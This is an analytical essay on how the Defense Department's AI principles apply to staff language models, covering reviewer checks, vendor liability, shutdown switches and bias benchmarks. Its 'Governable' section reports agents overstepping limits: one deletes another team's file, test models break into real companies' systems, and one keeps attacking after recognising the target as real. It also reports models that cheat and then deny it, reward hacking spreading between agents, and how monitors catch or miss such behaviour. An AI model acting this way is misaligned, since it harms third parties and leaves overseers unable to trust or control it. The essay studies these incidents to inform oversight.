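Several reviewers are better than one only if each can see the mistake. If the analyst, the planner and the lawyer each had an independent 20 percent chance of catching any given error, 256 of the original 500 would survive. In the clinic example, the planner and the lawyer had only the brief, so they had almost no chance of catching the error. Close to 400 errors would survive in that case, even though several people had signed the file.

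The department could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in practice summaries. Airport security agencies do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to test whether screeners notice them. An official could then require, say, an 80 percent catch rate for anything that goes into a target file. This would make "appropriate levels of judgment" a standard that a unit can pass or fail.

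However, an analyst who reads all twelve reports to check one page has saved little time by using the assistant. One solution is not to use it for such work. In 2023 the Navy recommended against any operational use of commercial language models, according to DeLaCerda's *Large Language Models*. That guidance is clear, but it is unlikely to last under a strategy requiring the whole department to adopt the models.

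DeLaCerda, an Air Force lawyer, also warns that as the models improve, military lawyers will have to ask whether refusing to use them breaches their duty to represent clients competently. An analyst with one night to read 300 reports could face a similar question, because without a model's imperfect summary, 250 of them might go unread.

### The comparison with human staff

Commanders have always relied on people who make mistakes. The board accepts this in its appendix on the law of war, where it quotes the department's manual describing wartime information as "often limited and unreliable". A tired lieutenant could confuse the May and June reports just as the assistant did, and nobody would say the commander had given up her judgment by reading the lieutenant's brief. If the assistant makes fewer mistakes than the lieutenant, the commander is better informed with it than without it.

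This argument is partly right, because relying on a machine's summary does not in itself abdicate responsibility. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, worry that commanders' judgment will interact with "algorithmic prioritizations rather than unfiltered situational data". But commanders have rarely had unfiltered data, since much of a staff's job is choosing what reaches them. Annett and Giordano are more persuasive about speed. Faster decisions leave less time for anyone to question the filter, and competition with other countries makes it harder to slow down. They want doctrine to specify where AI informs decisions and to keep responsibility for those decisions in the chain of command.

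The comparison between the lieutenant and the assistant is weaker on trust, because the commander doesn't have the same grounds for trusting both. She knows the lieutenant's record, and he could lose his career over a bad summary. She can ask how sure he is about the canal road, and he can remember that the June report puzzled him. The assistant will also answer such a question, but its explanation may not reflect how it produced the summary.

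Staffs that use the same model may also make the same errors. Suppose 100 staffs each summarize the same reports, and each lieutenant has an independent 5 percent chance of confusing the two dates. About five briefs will be wrong, and the other 95 will contradict them. If all the staffs use the same model, and it tends to confuse the dates in these reports, most of the briefs could be wrong in the same way. A commander who checked with another headquarters would then probably get the same wrong date. Differences in wording and randomness in the model's output would produce some variety, so the real pattern probably lies between these extremes. A shared model does make an error easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the department can search every other summary for it and the vendor may be able to fix it for all users at once.

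Armed forces trust fallible people because they train them for particular jobs, watch them work and remove the ones who do badly. The department can build a similar record for the assistant on a task such as summarizing intelligence reports, provided it tests the assistant on that task specifically. The comparison with human staff therefore supports relying on the assistant for tasks on which it has a known record, but gives much less support to relying on it for any request an officer might type.

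### What is known about the Iran war

The best-known reports of language models in American targeting come from the 2026 war with Iran. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in its bombardment, including for "target identification". Hegseth had already banned the company's services.

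"Target identification" could describe very different practices. Analysts might have used a model to search thousands of reports for possible sites and then checked each site themselves. Or officers might have approved a list the model generated with little scrutiny of their own. The phrase places the reported use close to the decision to use force, but it doesn't show how much anyone relied on the output.

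On the first day of the war, an American airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. His answer suggests that a vendor may be unable to see how a customer uses its model. It does not show whether a model contributed to the strike, and an outdated entry in an ordinary database could lead to the same disaster.

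To establish causation, an investigator would need the target file, its sources and the logs of any model the staff consulted, and would then have to determine whether the staff would have chosen the same target without the model. A report that a command used a model somewhere in a campaign is not enough to establish this for a single strike.

### The vendor's share of responsibility

The 2025 contracts provide for much of the communication with vendors that the board had hoped for. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. In them, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to brief the department on their models, forecast the risks of future ones and take part in simulated crises. Under an amendment to OpenAI's contract dated February 27, 2026, the company's engineers will also work inside the military to help staff use its system, and may deploy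 to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The government blacked out a section on "System Oversight" entirely.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She is right that their forecasts cannot replace independent assessment. But the vendor knows things about the model that nobody else does, so its forecasts are still worth asking for.

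The vendor's engineers also make it harder to say who is responsible. If one of them rewrites the assistant's standing instructions to make summaries shorter, the change might cause it to drop qualifications such as the clinic's opening. The 2019 principle would have made that engineer responsible along with everyone else, but the 2020 principle applies only to the official who accepted the change and may not have understood it.

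Indemnification can reduce a vendor's incentive to be careful, because the government agrees to cover what the vendor would owe to people its product harms. The board noted that some defense suppliers have this protection and that it may encourage them to accept more risk in development. Suppose a fault in a model will probably cause $50 million of harm for which the vendor is liable, and the vendor could fix it for $10 million. A vendor that has to pay for the harm will want to fix the fault. With a full indemnity, it has little reason to spend the $10 million unless it fears for its reputation or its next contract. The department may still have a good reason to grant an indemnity, since a company might otherwise refuse to supply a product when a single lawsuit could cost more than the contract earns.

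Courts sometimes protect contractors even without an indemnity. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court shielded military suppliers from certain claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that sells the department a ready-made language model may struggle to meet the first condition, because nobody wrote precise specifications for a model meant to handle any written task. If the assistant's supply plan sent a truck over a bridge too weak to carry it, the vendor might therefore be more likely to be held liable than the maker of a helicopter built to military order.

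## Governable: detecting unintended behavior and switching a model off

After a supply plan sends a truck over a weak bridge, somebody has to notice that the plans are wrong and stop using them before the next truck leaves. The governable principle addresses this. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended that AI systems fulfill their intended function, have the ability to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption", and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

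In 2020 the Department of Defense committed to detecting and avoiding "unintended consequences" and to having "the ability to disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. It dropped earlier references to automated shutdown and to escalation, meaning behavior that widens or intensifies a conflict. Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Jack Shanahan attributed most of the differences between the two sets of principles to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department.

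Dropping "escalatory" changes little because "unintended behavior" includes escalation, but dropping "automated" matters more. The 2020 wording permits an automatic cutoff but doesn't require one. An agent can complete dozens of steps while its user is away, so a cutoff that depends on a person may come too late.

### Why the board did not demand a complete off switch

Neither wording requires that people be able to disable every system completely. The Defense Innovation Board considered such a requirement but decided against it. It explained in a footnote that the department already has systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI "could constrain the Department". The board gave no example, but a ballistic missile in flight fits the description. In the same footnote, the board accepted that people may reasonably worry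 about AI systems learning to disobey commands, and mentioned the possibility of a "flash crash", in which automated systems trigger one another. It presented its wording as a response to both concerns.

The comparison with existing weapons is fair for a munition, whose flight soon ends, but it does not justify exempting an office chatbot, which runs for months on a server that somebody can disconnect. The comparison does apply to actions an agent has already taken, because switching off the model cannot undo a sent email or the deletion of a file's only copy.

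### The vehicle detector

To follow the principle, people have to state a system's intended function, detect departures from it, interrupt the system, and carry on safely without it. The last requirement is only implicit in the principle's two wordings. But the Defense Innovation Board wanted engineers to design complex systems for "isolation or graceful failure", and a shutdown would not be graceful if it stranded everyone who relies on the system.

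The vehicle detector is meant to mark vehicles in drone video from particular cameras over particular terrain. A simple program can detect departures from this function by comparing the detector's output with its output in testing. If the detector averaged four marks per frame in the tests and now averages 40 over a snowfield, the program raises an alarm. An analyst watching the same video can also see that the detector is marking haystacks. These checks are imperfect because a neural network can assign high confidence to its output on a scene unlike anything in its training data, and a few extra missed trucks would barely change the average.

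The board wanted a system to either halt or "reach-back" to a human operator for guidance when it leaves its domain of use. The detector can do either. If the operator switches it off, the boxes disappear and analysts watch the video unaided, as they did before Project Maven. They work more slowly and probably miss some vehicles, but they know how to do the job.

### What counts as unintended

The staff assistant's function is to help with any written task. Suppose an officer asks it for a one-page summary, which has to omit most of the material, and it leaves out the one dissenting report. Nobody intended that omission, but no instruction forbade it, so a monitor has no standard to check the summary against. The officer's request provides some guidance, but only for that task, and people often leave important conditions unstated. For example, few officers who ask for the fastest supply route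 would add that its bridges must be able to support the vehicles.

Listing what a system must not do is easier than defining its purpose. The department could forbid an agent to contact anything outside its network, delete files it did not create, or alter personnel records, whatever task a user gives it. Such a list would define "unintended behavior" fairly clearly for an agent's actions, even in a general-purpose system, but it would help little with the text the agent writes, because a false summary breaks none of those rules.

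### How often agents cheat

At the start of December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

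Cheating here includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should not cross. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A staff assistant with access to a shared drive could do the same.

The table combines rates from Gray Swan with others in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

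| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

GenAI.mil offers products from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families, though not necessarily the versions tested. The cheating rates of Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so an official who approves "Gemini" without specifying a version knows little about how closely to monitor its agents. In 1,000 runs under Gray Swan's conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times.

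Gray Swan writes its tests to expose hazards, and many office tasks offer fewer chances to cheat, so the rates in actual use are probably lower. The ranking is more useful to the department than the absolute figures.

### Models that entered outside networks

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work for the test. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, left the test environment and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's live database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun containing the damage by the time OpenAI's teams made contact. OpenAI's security staff had also noticed unusual activity.

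The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

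Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The task was to break into a fictional target, and the instructions set no limits on where to look. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as people intend. This assessment is largely convincing, and it illustrates the difficulty with intended functions. Nobody wanted the models to attack real companies, yet attacking what they found was consistent with the task as written.

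The explanation is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. In four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they do not establish that newer models behave better.

These were hacking tests run without the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI normally put around their products, so they are a poor guide to how often an officer's assistant would enter someone else's network. But similar events have continued. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* described a British evaluation in which agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three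 events in October, when agents in an outside evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, but did not access any private data.

The disclosures provide better evidence about detection. Anthropic had complete records of the April runs but did not discover the intrusions for about three months. If it had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking any of the six affected runs. When it searched specifically for internet access, it found all three incidents by the second day. The department could search an agent's logs for prohibited actions in the same way.

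### Noticing a wrong answer

When a language model writes a supply plan that relies on an impassable bridge, the plan reads as confidently and looks as tidy as a sound one. No error message appears, because the software is working normally. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something", at least in risky and immature applications. Language models can express doubt, but an officer cannot assume that an answer is correct just because the model expresses none.

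Asking a model whether it followed its instructions does not reliably detect unintended behavior. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

The department could have a second model check the first one's output, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating. Efroni instead builds test tasks with known opportunities to cheat, so that a program can record whether an agent takes one. This works well before deployment, but the requests officers type in daily use contain no such planted opportunities. NIST, the federal standards institute, used a software tool to search records of agent tests for cheating, and people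 confirmed each reported case. NIST still warned that the tool might have missed others.

False alarms are the other drawback of monitoring. Suppose staff make one million requests, and 100 of the outputs contain a serious fault. A monitor catches 90 of these but also flags 1 percent of the sound outputs, producing 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes each, checking all the alarms would take about 840 hours, or a week's work for 21 people. If two million users made 50 requests each in a week, the department would need about 2,100 people checking alarms full-time at these rates. It could limit monitoring to high-stakes work, but someone would have to identify that work beforehand.

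METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more encouraging. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception, including five in which an agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

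That is a good argument for keeping and reading logs. But METR could include only incidents that someone had found, so its collection would omit any that monitoring could not catch. Monitoring an agent's actions also helps little with the mistaken supply plan, because the log would contain a routine request and a plausible reply.

### Stopping one model for two million people

The staff assistant is easier to interrupt than a fielded weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link may be out of reach, but every GenAI.mil request passes through a central website, where an administrator can close access so that the next request fails. The same website can log each request and give everyone a corrected version of the assistant at once, without recalling any equipment. When Anthropic found signs of the intrusions, it stopped all its cyber tests the same day.

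The difficulty is that the switch may stop too much. If thousands of offices use one model and it begins to mishandle supply plans, shutting it down also stops translations, newsletters and medical summaries. Let f be the share of outputs with the fault, H the harm from a faulty output, and B the benefit of a sound one over whatever staff would do without the model. Shutting down does more good than harm if:

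fH > (1 − f)B, or H/B > (1 − f)/f

If one in 1,000 of a model's outputs is faulty, switching off the whole model does more good than harm only if a faulty output does more than 999 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If administrators can switch off supply planning alone, and 10 percent of supply plans are faulty, the threshold falls to nine times. The department therefore needs switches for particular tasks, offices and tools as well as one for the whole model. On an open chat page, blocking a task is harder than blocking an office, because a user can ask for a supply plan in many ways. Removing an agent's permission to send messages or change files is also simpler than blocking a task.

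The timing of an interruption also matters. Suppose an agent is correcting 400 linked supply records, and an administrator stops it after 250. The partly corrected set may be worse than the original. It is safer for the agent to work on a copy that replaces the original only after a person has checked the whole set. The board recommended designing systems for safe interruption, and working on a copy is an ordinary way to do this that requires no advance in AI.

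When several agents work together, stopping the one that misbehaved may not be enough. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks, and they could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record was empty, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents went on to cheat.

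The effect also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The tasks in these experiments had an automated check to pass, which much staff work lacks. Still, the results suggest that when a team of agents shares files, an administrator should isolate the bad output as well as stop the agent that wrote it. Agents that have already read the output may need to be restarted without any memory of it.

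### Working without the model

In another footnote, the Defense Innovation Board explained that "harm" under this principle may include damage to the department's ability to conduct operations or make decisions. By that definition, switching off a model can also be harmful. An intelligence section that had six people summarizing reports may have kept only two after adopting the model. If the model is switched off the night before an operation, those two cannot read every report, and the newer one may never have written a summary without it.

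The vehicle detector can create the same dependence, but only for one job. If an office uses the staff assistant for summaries, plans and evaluations, switching it off removes help with all of them at once. The office may not know how much it depends on the assistant, because staff adopted it one request at a time.

GenAI.mil gives its users a partial fallback, since someone who loses access to ChatGPT can open Gemini. Switching models works for drafting a letter, but it is riskier for an agent with instructions and checks tuned to a particular model, and it fails if the website or network goes down. The department still hadn't finished removing Anthropic's models from classified work in September, months after Hegseth ordered it, though the legal dispute may explain part of the delay.

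A unit can find out how much it depends on the model by working without it for a day. If a section needs its morning summary by six o'clock but cannot finish it until noon, the commander could train more people, shorten the summary or arrange a second model. For summaries that inform operations, a timed exercise is a much more definite test of the governable principle than asking whether an off switch exists.

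### Vendors and governments can switch it off too

The department can block its own staff from using a hosted model, but it needs a contract to make the vendor keep the model running and unchanged. A vendor may retire an old version to free computing capacity for a new one. It may also change a model's standing instructions, and a monitor trained on the model's earlier behavior may then miss faults or flag sound work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and barred its researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution with an unreleased model, but a vendor with the same control over a product could remove it from thousands of offices for reasons unrelated to their work.

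The public record does not show how far the department can prevent this. Officials blacked out the section on system oversight in OpenAI's contract, and The Intercept found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI. The Intercept is still waiting for the equivalent Google and xAI agreements on classified networks.

The government can also stop a vendor from supplying a model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on July 1. Any office that relied on either model and lost access would have needed a fallback for 19 days. A contracting officer can negotiate for advance notice before a vendor retires a product, but the vendor cannot promise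 to keep supplying it if the government orders it to stop.

An open-weight model on the department's own servers would be much less exposed to these interruptions, but the department would have to monitor and patch it itself. An office whose work cannot stop for 19 days could keep such a model in reserve, even if it normally uses a newer one.

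## Equitable: unintended bias and the values trained into a model

An office that switches to a backup model may get different advice, because every model picks up leanings from its training text and from the people who tune it. The equitable principle addresses these leanings. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended that the Defense Department "take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" in combat and non-combat systems "that would inadvertently cause harm to persons". Under the wording it adopted in 2020, the department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

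Dropping "harm to persons" made the principle broader and vaguer. It now covers a model's bias against a foreign government as well as against a sergeant, but no longer indicates which matters more. Both versions require only that the department take steps, so it could comply by making a sincere effort that failed. The word "unintended" also raises a problem for purchased models, because a vendor may intend a bias that the department doesn't know about, for example by training its model to be wary of Chinese proposals.

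### Why the board avoided the word "fair"

AI researchers usually call this subject fairness. The board avoided the term because the department wants an overwhelming, unfair advantage over its enemies, on the theory that this deters them from starting a fight.

The same reasoning led the board to expect the principle to matter more outside combat. The department already intends to harm its enemies where the law allows, and using AI to do so doesn't change the rules. But a promotion program trained on past decisions might repeat a pattern that leaders hoped to change. The board cited an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon that favored men after being trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. It also cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho's automated formula for disability benefits, which contained statistical errors and gave disproportionate results for different groups. The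 board wanted staff to have a way to dispute the results such tools produced about them.

The board also wanted systems to be "appropriately biased" so that they would target enemy combatants more successfully and reduce harm to civilians. For example, a designer might set a detector to miss a few enemy trucks rather than mark a civilian truck as an enemy one. In a footnote, it added that every system has some bias because people choose its data and its measures of success, and that "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading".

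### Error rates in a narrow system

Suppose a version of the vehicle detector also labels each vehicle as military or civilian. Testers run it on footage of 1,000 civilian vehicles in a northern district and 1,000 in a southern one. It mislabels 20 northern vehicles and 80 southern ones as military. The combined error rate is 5 percent, but southern vehicles are four times as likely to be mislabeled. The gap of 6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An engineer might find that southern farmers drive old army trucks, then add footage of those trucks to the training data and retrain the detector.

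Even then, equal error rates of one kind can leave another kind unequal. Let b be the share of vehicles that are military, t the share of military vehicles the detector labels correctly, and f the share of civilian vehicles it mislabels. The share of "military" labels that are correct is:

tb / (tb + f(1 − b))

Suppose retraining brings t to 90 percent and f to 4 percent in both districts. If half of 1,000 northern vehicles are military, the detector labels 450 of them correctly and mislabels 20 civilian ones, so 96 percent of its "military" labels are right. If only 5 percent of 1,000 southern vehicles are military, it labels 45 of them correctly and mislabels 38 civilian ones, so only 54 percent of its "military" labels are right. An official has to decide which of these rates matters most without guidance from the principle. But a tester can calculate all of them, and an official who sees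 the figures can send the detector back or forbid its use in the south.

### Why one comparison cannot cover the staff assistant

A tester can check personnel evaluations for bias by giving the staff assistant the same service record twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and having readers who don't know which is which rate the drafts. For translation, the tester can compare languages, counting changes of meaning as errors. For advice about foreign states, the tester can compare countries, but it isn't obvious that the assistant should treat them alike.

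Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) distinguish two meanings of bias in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. Bias can be a gap between a model's picture of the world and the real world, or a gap between that picture and an ideal, usually equal treatment. Research on race and sex mostly uses the second meaning. Choi and colleagues use the first for countries, because countries do behave differently. An assistant that rated sergeants with identical records differently would be biased in the second sense. An assistant that expected Russia and Britain to vote the same way at the United Nations would be wrong about the facts.

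Making many comparisons also produces false positives. With 200 uses and ten groups, there are 45 pairs of groups for each use and 9,000 comparisons in all. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, an unbiased assistant would appear biased in about 450 of them.

Some questions about countries have right answers. Choi and colleagues asked four older models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and compared the results with the real votes. A model scored +1 when it voted for a draft that the country had opposed, −1 for the reverse, and +0.5 or −0.5 when one of the two votes was an abstention. When voting as the United States, all four models supported the drafts more than the country had, with total scores from 16 to 24.5. GPT-4o mini scored −30 for both China and Russia, while the other three models came much closer to the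 real record. An intelligence office could use this test on any model it was considering.

Another test by Choi and colleagues is less convincing. They told the models that a resolution had been vetoed, when it had passed, and asked who had vetoed it. Mistral's model named Russia in about 584 of 650 cases. They count this as bias, but the question forces a guess, and an analyst who knew Russia's history of vetoes might well guess the same.

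### Advice on using force

Many foreign-policy questions have no agreed answer. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tried to measure models' leanings on such questions in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state rejects an old border treaty and must choose between accepting its neighbor's refusal to renegotiate and sending troops into the disputed area. The researchers swapped countries into the scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, put them to seven models, and compared the advice given to the United States, Britain, China, India and Russia.

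When choosing only between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B each recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. The models also differed widely from one another, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama model when a third option was available. The difference between countries largely held when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that applied to all five. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* later reported a similar difference in eight models, with France among the countries that received more forceful advice.

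Jensen and colleagues say their benchmark has no correct answers, so the figures don't show that the advice to Washington was too aggressive. The models may have learned from the record of American interventions, or picked up an assumption that strong armed forces make using force more practical. But the difference could still mislead an officer who used one of these models to play both sides of an exercise, because an unrealistically restrained China might make a risky plan look safe.

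### What newer models do

The models in that benchmark are now old. In July 2026, Chupilkin (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek in *Geopolitical alignment*. These models are newer, though no longer the latest. He asked them to score two dull but plausible policies from 0 to 100, a shared digital customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. He varied only the policy's named supporter. He ran each combination ten times, first asking for a score alone and then for a score with a short justification. The table averages the scores across both policies.

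| Model and request | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini, score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini, with reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
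| DeepSeek, score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some of the difference may be sensible. A Russian-backed cyber-reporting system could carry risks that an American-backed one does not, and Chupilkin accepts that trust can matter to whether a policy works. He objects that the model applies this judgment without being asked and without disclosing how much weight it carries. An analyst who compares only the scores would not know that the supporter's name had lowered a proposal's score by 20 or 40 points. Asking for reasons isn't a neutral check either, since it raised Gemini's scores for China and Russia and lowered DeepSeek's.

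A second experiment points the other way. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) had the same four model families vote on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted since 1946. The models were told to judge the text and not to represent any country. On a scale built from countries' voting records since 2001, all four were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia. GPT-5 supported 96.1 percent of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

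That doesn't make GPT-5 pro-Russian. One of those resolutions affirmed a right to food and passed by 187 votes to 2, and a model that judges a text by its stated aims will approve of many such resolutions. A simpler measure of agreement put GPT-5 closest to China. Still, an official would conclude that these models are pro-Western after seeing only the first experiment, or that they are out of step with Washington after seeing only the second. The same model could produce both results, so a single "bias score" would be of little use to a buyer.

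The language a model is used in can also affect how threatening its statements are. Mehmetcik (2026), in *The Shibboleth Effect*, ran a fictional maritime crisis ten times in English and ten times in Turkish, with six models playing different parties. Another model scored how threatening each statement was, from 0 to 1. Llama 4's average rose from 0.645 in English to 0.765 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185. GPT-4o showed no detectable change. The samples are small, and each model kept one role throughout, so the role may explain part of the effect. Llama 4, for instance, played a state modeled on Greece in a dispute with one modeled on Turkey. Still, an office that works with allies in several languages has reason to repeat its tests in each language.

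### From "equitable" to "objective"

While researchers were measuring these leanings, the department changed what it wanted from vendors. In his January 2026 Department of War strategy memorandum, Hegseth discussed "responsible AI" under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and "social ideology" had no place in the department, and he barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with objectively truthful answers. He gave the department's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity and make them a primary criterion for purchases. That deadline passed in April, and the department does not appear to have published any benchmarks.

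Hegseth was blunter in a speech at SpaceX three days after signing the memorandum. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities", which the department would use securely and within the law. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the memorandum does not mention ethical use. The memorandum also does not expressly repeal the 2020 principles, whose formal status is a separate question.

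In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Vought (2025), director of the White House budget office, gave agencies the detailed rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

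The department put this into its purchasing rules on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, the department's head of contracting policy, called compliance mandatory and issued three templates. The office that wants a model uses the first to choose how much the vendor must disclose. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Offices may adapt all three to the risk of the purchase.

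Vought requires agencies to request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Leading vendors already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance can ask for:

- the standing instructions that shape answers on uncertain or disputed questions
- the kinds of output the vendor's filters block
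- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a regulator other than the US federal government

Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. He exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. Classified intelligence work is therefore exempt. An unclassified personnel system would normally be covered, because the legal definition of a national security system excludes routine administrative uses.

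### The same problem under another name?

A supporter of the new rules can argue that they serve the equitable principle's purpose of keeping unwanted values out of the department's software. They do this better in one respect, because the 2020 principle never specified what a contracting officer should request, and the new rules provide a list of documents and contract wording. Under Vought's memo, the agency can also end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor's tests with paired political prompts are close in method to Chupilkin's experiment, and the duty to acknowledge uncertainty would be useful in almost any staff work.

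The texts match less well on intent, because the equitable principle concerns unintended bias, while the rule for developers forbids judgments they encode intentionally. Nobody has shown that Google meant Gemini to take nearly 50 points off a policy because Russia supported it. If the effect came from the training text by accident, Google would not have broken that rule. The truth-seeking principle might cover the effect, but only if a score of 36 for a customs platform can be false. In the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, a critic of the January memorandum asks what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". The privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other organizations called similar requirements in draft civilian contract terms "ill-defined".

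Although the department had already dropped the words "harm to persons" in 2020, during Trump's first term, critics can argue that the change removes people's protection from harm. Hegseth's definition keeps the duty to obey the law, and laws against discrimination still protect many of the department's staff. But those laws mostly help someone after a bad decision, while the equitable principle called for precautions beforehand.

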